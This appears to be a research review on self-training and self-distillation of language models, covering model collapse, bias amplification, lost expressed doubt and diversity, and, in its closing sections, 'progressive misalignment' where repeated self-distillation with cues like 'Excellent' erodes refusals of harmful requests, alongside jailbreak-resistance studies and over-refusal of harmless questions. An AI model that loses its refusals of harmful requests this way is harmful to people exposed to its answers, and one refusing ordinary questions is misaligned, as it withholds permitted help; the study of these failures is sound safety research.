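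Riis distinguishes more generally between filters, using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. In these models, filtering for typical text leads to a shallow, stable body of text, while filtering for correctness or novelty can preserve deeper structure. The proofs don't cover modern language models, but they suggest why filtering by confidence and filtering with a proof checker can have opposite effects.

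### Keeping real data

The best-known defence against collapse is to add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In every round they trained a new model from scratch, either on the latest synthetic stories alone or on all the stories so far. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic in one sense.)

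The smallest model had a loss of 1.82 on held-out original stories after the first round. By the fourth round, replacing the data had raised the loss to 2.39, while accumulating it had lowered the loss to 1.74. Part of that improvement may come from longer training, since the accumulated dataset was four times as large. But size doesn't explain the whole difference, because an equally large dataset written entirely by the latest model gave a loss of 2.18. Replacement did much worse when the model's predictions were sharpened by writing the stories at a temperature of 0.3. The loss then reached 9.85 by the tenth round, whereas accumulation at the same temperature still gave 1.75 in the fourth.

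For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues show why accumulation helps. Let E be the error of the first model. After n rounds the error is

- E · n when synthetic data replace the old data,
- E · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) when the latest model writes an ever larger dataset,
- E · (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) when data accumulate.

Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error has grown by a factor of 1.55 under accumulation, compared with 10 and 2.9 in the other two cases.

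Even when accumulation keeps error bounded, the model can still get worse. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses became rarer. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model in such a loop does worse than one trained only on real data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports a proof that accumulation can't improve performance from round to round. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that accumulated synthetic data may make a model better at what it already does well and worse at what it does badly, so average scores can hide losses.

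The most serious theoretical challenge comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. With many more examples than input features, the error is approximately

σ² d/n + p² c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels, d the number of features, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² how far the synthetic labels are from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Progress therefore stops at a floor unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

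Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, but by collapse they mean this floor, which can be very low. If σ² and c² both equal one, the floor is 0.01 with a 10% synthetic share and 0.0001 with a 1% share. With a 1% share, error from limited data exceeds the floor until there are 10,000 examples per feature. The floor also depends on c² staying fixed. If the generator's mistakes came only from limited data, c² would shrink as the generator trained on more data.

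The two papers are therefore compatible. Accumulating data can keep error from growing without limit even when a fixed share of systematically wrong data stops it from falling. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on children's stories and found that moderate shares of synthetic data slowed its progress, which they expect to plateau eventually. In their regression experiments, repeatedly mixing equal amounts of real and synthetic data did worse than training on the real half alone.

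How much real data is needed remains unsettled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more is needed than earlier work implied, and that small fixed proportions are not enough. Zenil and colleagues give a sufficient condition: a simple model converges on the true distribution if the corrections towards real data add up without limit over the rounds and sampling noise becomes negligible relative to them. Adding real data only once, at the start, does not meet the first requirement.

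### When the sampler itself causes drift

Most language models write one token at a time, and without truncation their samples follow their predictions exactly. Masked diffusion language models start with blank positions and fill in several at each step, choosing each token independently of the others in that step. If two positions must always match, filling them together can produce a mismatch. A model trained on such samples would lose some of the connection between the positions, even if it learned the samples perfectly.

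Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, calculates how fast this happens. When the sampler fills four random positions at a time in blocks of 32, a weak dependence between two positions in a block keeps 28/31, or about 90%, of its strength per round. If the model learns perfectly in every round, about 36% remains after ten rounds. If half of every training set were real data, the dependence would settle at about 91% of its original strength.

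Han then trained two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for four rounds on their own answers to grade-school mathematics questions. The models fill a window of 256 tokens and mark the end of an answer with a special token. The average position of the first end token moved from 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream. Text continued after that token. Accuracy fell from 13.5% to 3.0% for LLaDA and from 5.8% to 2.3% for Dream.

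To separate the causes, Han also had the models write one token at a time after the first round of training. For LLaDA, learning errors had moved the end token about 52 positions earlier, and parallel sampling had moved it about 48. For Dream, the figures were 24 and 26. Han doesn't know why training on these samples makes a model stop even earlier than the samples do.

The usual remedies didn't fix the problem. When Han trained LLaDA only on answers with the correct final number, its score rose to 21.7%, but the first end token still moved to position 48. The correct number almost always came after the end token, where the scoring program could still find it. When half of the training set was real data, the end token moved to position 61 and the score fell to 3.2%.

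These runs filled random positions, which gives poor answers even before training. The usual method keeps the tokens the model is most confident about. With that method, LLaDA's score fell from 61.2% to 50.1% over four rounds and its answers became more alike. Filtering for correct answers prevented the fall in accuracy but made the answers even more similar. The sampler's share of the drift comes from a choice, since writing one token at a time would remove it, but much of the appeal of these models is that they can write several tokens at once.

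### What would show that collapse is unavoidable

To show convincingly that collapse is inherent, researchers would have to remove the known avoidable causes and still find a decline. They would train the model on untruncated samples, with a separate seed for each request, a single pass over the data and no filter based on the model's own confidence. The run would need to last for tens of rounds and include both long and short answers. Researchers would then repeat it with ten times as much generated text. If performance fell just as fast, sampling noise couldn't be the main cause, and the remaining candidate would be error in the learning itself.

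Some existing results point that way. Nakamura and colleagues' models declined slightly even with samples large enough to make sampling noise tiny. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that two to five times as much synthetic data gave minimal protection in loops that generated clinical text and chest X-rays. But the largest X-ray set had only 2,500 images, so sampling noise may still have mattered there.

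Developers rarely discard their real data, so showing that a closed loop must decline wouldn't show that their models will too. The relevant experiment would hold the amount of real text and computing power fixed, add generated text in realistic proportions and train models on larger and larger datasets. Strong model collapse predicts that these models' progress will level off while models trained only on real text keep improving. So far, the language-model experiments have shown slower progress but no clear plateau.

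The answer also depends on what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) forecasts that models trained on accumulating real and synthetic data won't suffer a catastrophic rise in error but will lose some rare kinds of data, at an unknown rate. That loss would not show up in an experiment that tracked only average accuracy.

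## What drifts while accuracy holds: social bias, expressed doubt and variety

A model's average accuracy can stay level while other features of its output change. Sumit and colleagues' model, for example, became overconfident while its accuracy barely moved. Social bias, expressions of doubt, the variety of answers and refusals of harmful requests can also change unnoticed.

Drift here means any unintended change in a model's tendencies. Amplification is drift that strengthens a tendency the model already had. Small samples can shift a 60/40 split in either direction, while sharpening causes amplification. If a model refers to nurses as "she" 60% of the time, five rounds of training on its own text, sampled at a temperature of 0.9, raise the share to 67%, assuming it learns perfectly each round.

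### Gender gaps in synthetic biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 professional biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote synthetic biographies and trained on them for five rounds. In one version it completed human biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it wrote about half the text. In another it wrote new biographies after seeing three human examples. The researchers ran each version twice, once carrying the trained model into the next round and once restarting every round from the same earlier model. A control model kept training on the human biographies.

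To measure bias, they showed the model a biography and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as physician for a nurse. The gender gap for a profession is the model's accuracy on men's biographies minus its accuracy on women's. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap across professions. They also tracked MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gender was the only social attribute they studied.

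| Training after the first human biographies | Final gender gap (points) | Accuracy on professions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| Human biographies, continued | 12.6 | 74.3% | 34.6% |
| Completed biographies, continued | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| New biographies, continued | 13.5 | 71.7% | 24.6% |
| Completed biographies, restarted | 17.9 | 78.0% | 39.1% |
| New biographies, restarted | 18.9 | 81.8% | 37.3% |

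The last row is the clearest case of bias growing while accuracy held. MMLU fell in every run, including the control. After four rounds, it was 33.8% for the model that kept training on completed biographies and 34.6% for the control, while their gender gaps were 20.4 and 12.6 points. An engineer watching only MMLU would have seen a problem but had no reason to suspect bias. Perplexity was even less useful. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in that run, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's training text, which the model had partly written.

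A small gap isn't always a good sign. In the model that kept training on new biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank to 13.5, while the model's MMLU score fell to about the level of random guessing among four options. The gap probably shrank because the model was getting worse for everyone.

The overall gap also reflects changes other than amplification. In the run on completed biographies with continued training, the gap grew in its original direction for 14 professions, shrank for five, reversed for eight and stayed at zero for one. For nurses, the model's advantage on women's biographies rose from 9 points to 43. For attorneys, its advantage on men's biographies rose from 21 points to 49. For software engineers, a 5-point advantage on women's biographies became a 6-point advantage on men's, which moved the model towards the stereotype but did not amplify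 its earlier error. The gaps for some professions swung widely from round to round, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single profession's figure.

Other tests of gender bias gave mixed results. In the same run, the score on SoFA, a set of stereotype probes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. But on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives the more stereotyped of two sentences a higher probability, the share fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The experiment is good evidence that gender gaps can grow without showing up on ordinary benchmarks, though only for one small model.

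### Political slant and uneven accuracy

People who get poor results from a model may stop using it, which leaves fewer of their requests in the next training set. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* by lowering one group's share of the prompts in each round. They call a model "performative" when its behaviour changes the data it will later learn from.

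In one task, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters continued American news articles, and a separate classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. After three rounds of training on its own continuations, the share judged right-leaning had risen from 55.9% to 71.4%. The share of prompts from left-leaning articles also fell over those rounds, but when the model was trained on real articles in the same changing mix, the right-leaning share rose only to 59.8%. The changing mix therefore accounts for about 4 of the 15.5 points, and the synthetic text for most of the rest.

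This barely showed in the MMLU score, which fell from 58.2% to 56.5%. It showed more clearly in a gibberish detector's average score for the text, which fell from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3. When the researchers retrained from the base model in each round, the right-leaning share reached 64.9% with synthetic text and 60.9% with real articles. Carrying the weights forward therefore seems to have made the slant grow faster.

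Wang and colleagues found that a different kind of bias shrank. They let easy and hard mathematics questions stand for two groups of users, and the accuracy gap between the groups narrowed. Keeping old data in the training set slowed the narrowing and helped preserve mathematical ability, which suggests that the gap narrowed at least partly because the model got worse.

Their remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a scoring rule decides which to keep. The score for answer y to prompt x is

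R(x, y) = α₁ r₁(x, y) + α₂ r₂(x, y) + r₃

where r₁ is a quality score between 0 and 1, r₂ records whether the answer has the same leaning as the prompt, and r₃ is an optional rule for the task. The method also generates and keeps more answers for the disadvantaged group. With both weights set to 1, a left-leaning continuation of a left-leaning article with a quality of 0.7 scores 1.7, and beats a right-leaning one with a quality of 0.9. Wang and colleagues report that this reduces the bias. The correction comes from outside the loop, though, and someone has to know which bias to look for.

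General defences against collapse may not stop bias from growing. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a similar experiment with the much smaller GPT-2, in which right-leaning bias grew in every cycle. Accumulating data did not prevent this, even when the other symptoms of collapse were under control.

### How a teacher with the solution trains away doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "perhaps" before they revise a step. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten such words in the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and varied the help in its prompt:

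| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the model had little need to check its reasoning for mistakes. Its answers became much shorter, and even per 1,000 tokens they contained only a third as many doubt words.

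A student trained to match this teacher learns the confident style without having the solution that justified it. Suppose the student has just written a doubtful step and gives "wait" a next-word probability of 0.30, while the teacher gives it 0.02. Training then makes "wait" less likely. Robert and Qader describe the teacher's signal for each token as the log of its probability with the solution divided by its probability without it, which is the reward in Shenfeld and colleagues' method applied token by token. The signal is about −2.7 for "wait" and positive for words that the solution makes more predictable. The loss doesn't account for the student having to work without the solution.

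Kim and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers that it had written either without help or with the full solution. Average scores were:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

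A filter for correct answers would have accepted both training sets, yet training on one of them severely reduced accuracy. The sets also differed in length, at about 12,000 and 2,000 tokens per answer, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the missing doubt caused the drop. The researchers also trained a model with GRPO, penalising the ten doubt words directly. Accuracy fell again, though less than under self-distillation. Suppressing the words evidently does harm, but the answers also became shorter, so part of the harm may come from less reasoning overall.

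On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. With a frozen teacher that saw full solutions, the DeepSeek model's score fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO slightly raised both. Scores fell further when the teacher was a slowly updated moving average of the student, which let the teacher grow more confident as the student did. Hübotter and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues had found a moving average slightly better than a frozen teacher, but on tasks where the student had less need to express doubt.

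### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The same method improved results in chemistry and programming, where answers also became shorter and more confident. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from mathematics to how familiar the test problems were. The chemistry questions came from only six main types, and the programming tests reused the training problems. The mathematics training set had about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems were not among them.

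To check this, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on between one and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. Scores on unseen problems fell most with the smallest training sets, and were still below the model's starting point with the full collection. A team that tested only on problems like those in training could therefore see shorter answers and higher scores while the model got worse at other problems.

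A teacher that is nearly always right can still make its student worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that, for a broad family of losses that includes those of both main self-distillation methods, a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's expected reward.

Training a student to match a slightly better teacher can at first make the student worse. Suppose the student gives a right answer and two wrong ones probabilities of (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), and the teacher gives them (0.11, 0.89, 0). The first training step raises the likelier wrong answer's logit nine times as much as the right answer's, so the right answer's probability falls. Training until the two distributions matched would raise it to 0.11, but a network that shares its weights among many questions may never match all its targets.

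### Three levers and the evidence for them

Robert and Qader's review treats narrowing as a symptom that engineers can influence through three "levers": how much weight each token gets, what privileged context the teacher sees, and how the guidance changes during training.

Token weighting matters because a few decisions determine where a solution goes, while most tokens are routine. In one study that the review covers, 6.8% of the student's tokens were highly uncertain, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. The proposed remedy adds forward KL at the tokens where the teacher is uncertain, which rewards the student for giving probability to several continuations. Another team estimates that training on only the half of tokens that push towards success would make the signal 10 to 15 times better. That estimate requires knowing in advance which tokens help, and no method has yet produced an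 actual gain from it.

According to the review, privileged context helps only if the student can reconstruct the information when working alone. Some comparisons support this. A critique that corrected only the wrong steps of the student's own answer beat a full reference solution by 5.27 points. In another experiment, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had only the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps. But the teacher in the second experiment was a stronger model, so the result isn't direct evidence about self-distillation.

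The rule also seems too broad. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model facts about recent disasters that it could not have worked out for itself, and the model learned them well. The rule is more plausible for methods of reasoning than for facts, and the review covers only mathematical reasoning.

The guidance can change either by updating the teacher's weights to follow the student or by showing the teacher less of the solution as the student improves. One method that adjusts how much the teacher sees gained 0.95 to 2.33 points on three Qwen3 models. Robert and Qader call this the least explored of the three levers.

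The framework organises the evidence well but includes no new experiments. Its sources are mostly preprints less than six months old, on small models from one family. None of the studies it covers compares all the kinds of privileged context under self-distillation using the same models and tests.

### Variety that doesn't depend on the question

A model's output can lose variety while staying accurate, as was already known in 2023. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models on generated logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check unambiguously. The expressions stayed correct but became less varied. Fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

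Measures of variety can mislead. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results. The model made five attempts at each question, and the teacher saw one that had succeeded. Training led the model to reuse reasoning and search templates that had little to do with the question. The researchers call this decoding collapse and warn that the outputs can still look diverse.

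Information theory shows how this is possible:

I(question; output) = H(output) − H(output | question)

Here H is entropy. If a model picks one of 100 templates at random regardless of the question, its outputs have high entropy both overall and for each question. The two terms are equal, so the outputs carry no information about the question. A test that counts different phrases would still score the model well.

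Accuracy did not hold in this experiment, and the share of successful attempts stayed near zero for much of training. An ordinary benchmark would therefore have revealed the failure, though not its cause. Yang and colleagues describe the templates but do not report how often they occurred. A slowly updated teacher stabilised training and raised the average score on seven tests from 0.114 to 0.206, well below GRPO's 0.348.

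Plain self-training can also make text look richer than it is. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five models, from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on their own text for eleven generations. By the last generation, GPT-2 used 126% more connectives such as "however" and "moreover", and 44% more hedges. Questions fell by 92%, parentheses by 57% and passive constructions by 56%. Yet common measures of complexity rose, as words became longer and vocabulary varied more within each passage. The sampler penalised repeated words, which may have contributed to the varied vocabulary.

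Liu proposes that a grammatical form disappears faster the more nested relationships it requires. Across the five models, nesting predicted the rate of decline better than rarity did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. A GPT-2 model trained on fresh human text showed no such pattern. But this explanation is less well established than the changes in style themselves, because it has large exceptions. Exclamation marks fell by 99% in GPT-2 even though they need no complex grammar, and parentheses rose by 723% in one of the other models.

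Liu's list of hedges and Kim and colleagues' list of doubt words both include "perhaps" and "maybe". These words became more common when models copied their own essays and less common when a student copied a teacher that had the solution. Self-targets can therefore raise or lower expressed doubt, depending on what the sampling or the privileged context favours. A hedge in an essay may also have little to do with reconsidering a step in a proof.

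### When narrower output is what a user wants

Someone who asks one question and reads one answer may not care how many other answers the model could have given. For this user the relevant figure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability c on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

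and researchers average this over all problems. Take two problems. A model that solves each 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 99.7%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other has 50% for both. The second model is better for a single attempt and much worse for sixteen.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds this pattern when the teacher sees one of the model's own correct answers. That answer usually follows the model's most common method, so training favours this method over rarer ones that also work. Robert and Qader report that on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@1 rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model therefore failed all sixteen attempts on about five more problems in every 100. Its token entropy was still higher than that of a model trained with GRPO,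 so measuring entropy would not have revealed the loss. The paper doesn't cover teachers that see error messages or other outside feedback. The loss isn't inevitable, since Shenfeld and colleagues' gains from expert answers persisted at up to 128 attempts.

The objection therefore holds for a user who needs one answer to a familiar kind of question, because the trained model is slightly better at that. It doesn't hold for a programmer who can run sixteen candidate programs and keep one that works. It also doesn't hold for a developer who plans further reinforcement learning, because a correct answer that never appears can't earn a reward. On unfamiliar mathematics, Kim and colleagues' student models lost accuracy even on single attempts, so narrower reasoning didn't help users who needed only one answer either. A user who wants more predictable answers can often get them from the original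 model by lowering its temperature or taking a vote among several answers, which leaves its rarer solutions available for other uses.

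## How repeated self-distillation can weaken safety behaviour

Repeated self-distillation can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the teacher context irrelevant to the question, such as the word "Excellent", and used each updated model as the teacher for the next update. Within about a hundred updates, models that had refused most harmful requests were answering nearly all of them. The researchers call this progressive misalignment.

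### Twenty requests and a one-word cue

The main experiments used the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Another language model wrote 20 harmful requests on subjects such as weapons and crime. At first, both models refused these requests or answered them in a way the researchers judged safe. Each update used one request and one newly generated answer. In the off-policy version, the teacher saw the cue before writing the answer. In the on-policy version, the cue came after the student's answer, as a user's reply would.

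The cues "Excellent" and "I like Owls" don't encourage a model to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers added them to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed level or fell. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

The researchers measured the result on two benchmarks that contained none of the training requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe questions and measures how many the model answers instead of refusing. StrongREJECT has 313 and measures how harmful the answers are. The main results are averages over three random seeds.

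Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 after only 120 updates, and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 after only 80. With "I like Owls", Phi-4's compliance rose to 89%. On-policy training took several hundred updates or more and had a weaker effect. Compliance reached between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", though it reached 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". StrongREJECT scores also rose sharply. With the control cue, misalignment stayed about the same or fell. Scores for grade-school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change.

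The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen3 model. One version was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals and began by praising them, but Qwen3's compliance still rose, to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

These users were less neutral than they sound. In the on-policy version, they had to be positive about every answer, so they also praised the model's compliance once it started to comply. In the off-policy version, the user spoke first and expressed a preference for clear explanations, which may favour answering over refusing.

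### How a small push could add up

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, and that repeated training compounds the shift. They found that the trained model moved steadily away from the original, mostly in those first tokens. These tokens matter because an answer that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. When they gave a small model a safety instruction, its predictions changed most in the first ten tokens of the answer.

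Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose an answer can open in only two ways, one that complies and one that refuses. Let g be the logit of the first minus the logit of the second, so the probability of complying is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The cue adds a fixed amount b to g. If the student matches the teacher completely and then becomes the next teacher, after n rounds

g_n = g_0 + n·b

If the model starts with a 1% chance of complying and b is 0.5, the cue raises the chance to only 1.6% in the first round, which few tests would detect. But the chance reaches 11% after five rounds, 60% after ten and 95% after fifteen. With a frozen teacher, the cue always adds 0.5 to the original g, so the student stops at 1.6%. With a moving-average teacher, each step shifts the teacher by α·b if the student keeps up. At α = 0.05, 200 steps produce the same shift as ten rounds.

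The experimental results match the illustration about frozen teachers. Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher in the off-policy version, or when they used ordinary fine-tuning on the starting teacher's answers. But both runs reused the same 20 safe answers, so they don't separate the effect of a moving teacher from the effect of training on fresh answers.

The cue's effect must change as the model changes, or differ between the training requests and the benchmark. "Excellent" and "I like Owls" did not raise the original models' compliance, so a constant push b would be zero or negative, and compliance would never rise however many rounds followed. One possibility is that the cue first makes a stock refusal less likely and another safe opening more likely, and a further push then leads from that opening to compliance. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis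 and don't yet know which properties of a cue matter.

The model trains on its own safe answers only at the start. Once the teacher starts producing harmful answers, the off-policy student trains on them directly, which would speed up the weakening of safety behaviour.

Progressive misalignment also differs from subliminal learning, in which a teacher passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. In the usual experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers prompt a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats. That teacher has the trait from the beginning, whereas in progressive misalignment the first teacher refuses the training requests and the tendency to comply develops over successive updates. The owl cue resembles a subliminal-learning prompt, but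 a liking for owls wouldn't explain why a model answers harmful questions.

### How far the result reaches

Harmful training requests aren't necessary, but harmless ones don't reliably produce the effect. In early trials, randomly generated benign prompts did not make the models less safe. The researchers then searched for benign prompts that would push a model towards compliance. They used harmful questions to guide the search but did not train on them. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" on several sets of prompts:

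| Training prompts | Version | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | Off-policy | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | Off-policy | 72% | 90% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random benign | On-policy | 14% | 75% |
| Benign, selected as most risky | Off-policy | 83% | 70% |
| Benign, selected as most risky | On-policy | 53% | 70% |
| Benign, selected as least risky | Off-policy | 28% | 55% |
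| Benign, selected as least risky | On-policy | 23% | 47% |

Phi-4's compliance roughly doubled even on the prompts that the search rated least risky. This is hard to reconcile with the early trials on random prompts, for which Abdel Sadek and colleagues give no figures, and harmless prompts may be a bigger problem for Phi-4 than those trials suggested. Qwen3 became safer on the least risky prompts and after on-policy training on the mixed set. These results are only roughly comparable because the training settings differed, and each result for a mixed set comes from a single trained model.

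For the riskiest benign prompts, the effect was smaller on StrongREJECT than on SORRY-Bench. Off-policy, StrongREJECT scores reached 24% for Qwen3 and 21% for Phi-4. On-policy, Phi-4 reached 18% and Qwen3's score did not change significantly. Many of the answers that SORRY-Bench counted as compliance may therefore have contained little harmful detail.

The researchers' choice of checkpoints (saved versions of a model) also makes the figures look worse than those from a typical run. They discarded checkpoints with more than 5% degenerate output, which appears if training goes on long enough. From the rest, they chose the one with the highest combined misalignment score on a held-out part of the two benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to show that a failure can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often a developer would encounter it.

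The effect grew with model size when the researchers trained six Qwen3 models off-policy with the cue "Excellent". Compliance fell in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but in the largest, which has 32 billion, it rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, so a cue shifts their predictions further. But the smaller models also complied more before this training, which left less room for an increase. The tests covered two model families and stopped at 32 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the trend continues in larger models.

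### Self-distillation as safety training

Other teams have used self-distillation to make models safer. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) put an instruction to refuse in front of harmful requests and had a frozen copy of the model write the answers. It discarded any answers that a safety classifier rejected, then fine-tuned the model on the rest, together with the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers fell from 38.21% to 9.63%. Its average reasoning score rose from 74.47% to 77.18%, and it refused 2.8% of harmless test requests, up from 0.8%. The classifier that filtered the training answers also graded the answers to harmful test requests, so the safety improvement may be overstated.

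Consistency training gives the extra text to the student instead of the teacher. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected a model's refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. They trained the model to give the same answers when a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a refusal, surrounded the request. The starting model wrote all the answers, and training made one pass over them. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe if its original answers were unsafe. For this reason, they kept only requests that the model had refused when they were plainly worded.

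With a frozen teacher, a developer can estimate a cue's effect before training. Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 safety instructions turned the original model's unsafe answers into safe ones. They then trained three models with three of these instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and the instructions that had worked better beforehand always produced safer models. This check would have missed "Excellent" and "I like Owls", because neither cue made the original model less safe.

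Even a cue that favours safety can have unwanted effects. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher written safety principles and trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Judges preferred the trained model to the original in 64.5% of comparisons on safety, but in only 25% on helpfulness. Its answers became shorter and more formulaic, and it refused a question about how circuses train elephants that the original model had answered sensibly. The principles had made the teacher terse and cautious, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL amplified this in the student. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a related problem, in which safety instructions change the teacher's style so much that irrelevant tokens dilute the safety signal.

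*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate test of moving teachers, in safety training. Models refuse more reliably in English than in languages with less training data, so the teacher saw an English version of each harmful request and an instruction to reason in English, while the student saw only the version in another language. With a frozen teacher and on-policy training, the success rate of harmful requests in ten languages fell from 21.21% to 2.03% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Swahili, which was not among the training languages, it fell from 69.52% to 4.13%.

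Qin and colleagues then let the teacher follow the student as a moving average, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. MultiJail and PKU-SafeRLHF are sets of harmful requests, and MMMLU is a multilingual test of knowledge:

| Teacher's update rate α | Attack success, MultiJail | Attack success, PKU-SafeRLHF | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.68% | 22.08% | 64.65% |
| 0 (frozen) | 10.04% | 7.62% | 66.76% |
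| 0.01 | 12.03% | 6.70% | 65.59% |
| 0.02 | 14.67% | 6.74% | 64.62% |
| 0.05 | 35.49% | 22.24% | 58.46% |

At the fastest rate, the model did worse on MultiJail than with no training, even though its teacher's context favoured safety. Such a context therefore doesn't guarantee a safe model when the teacher changes during training. However, the attack success rate counts invalid answers as well as unsafe ones, and the drop in MMMLU suggests that the model was getting worse in general. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models became harmful but kept their other abilities and still wrote coherently, so the two failures may have different causes.

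*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments with simulated users, using about 50,000 exchanges from logged conversations for training. The teacher is the current model with the user's next message added to its input, so the teacher changes at every update. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the instruction-following score from 83.9% to 85.0%. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, stayed at about 36.5%.

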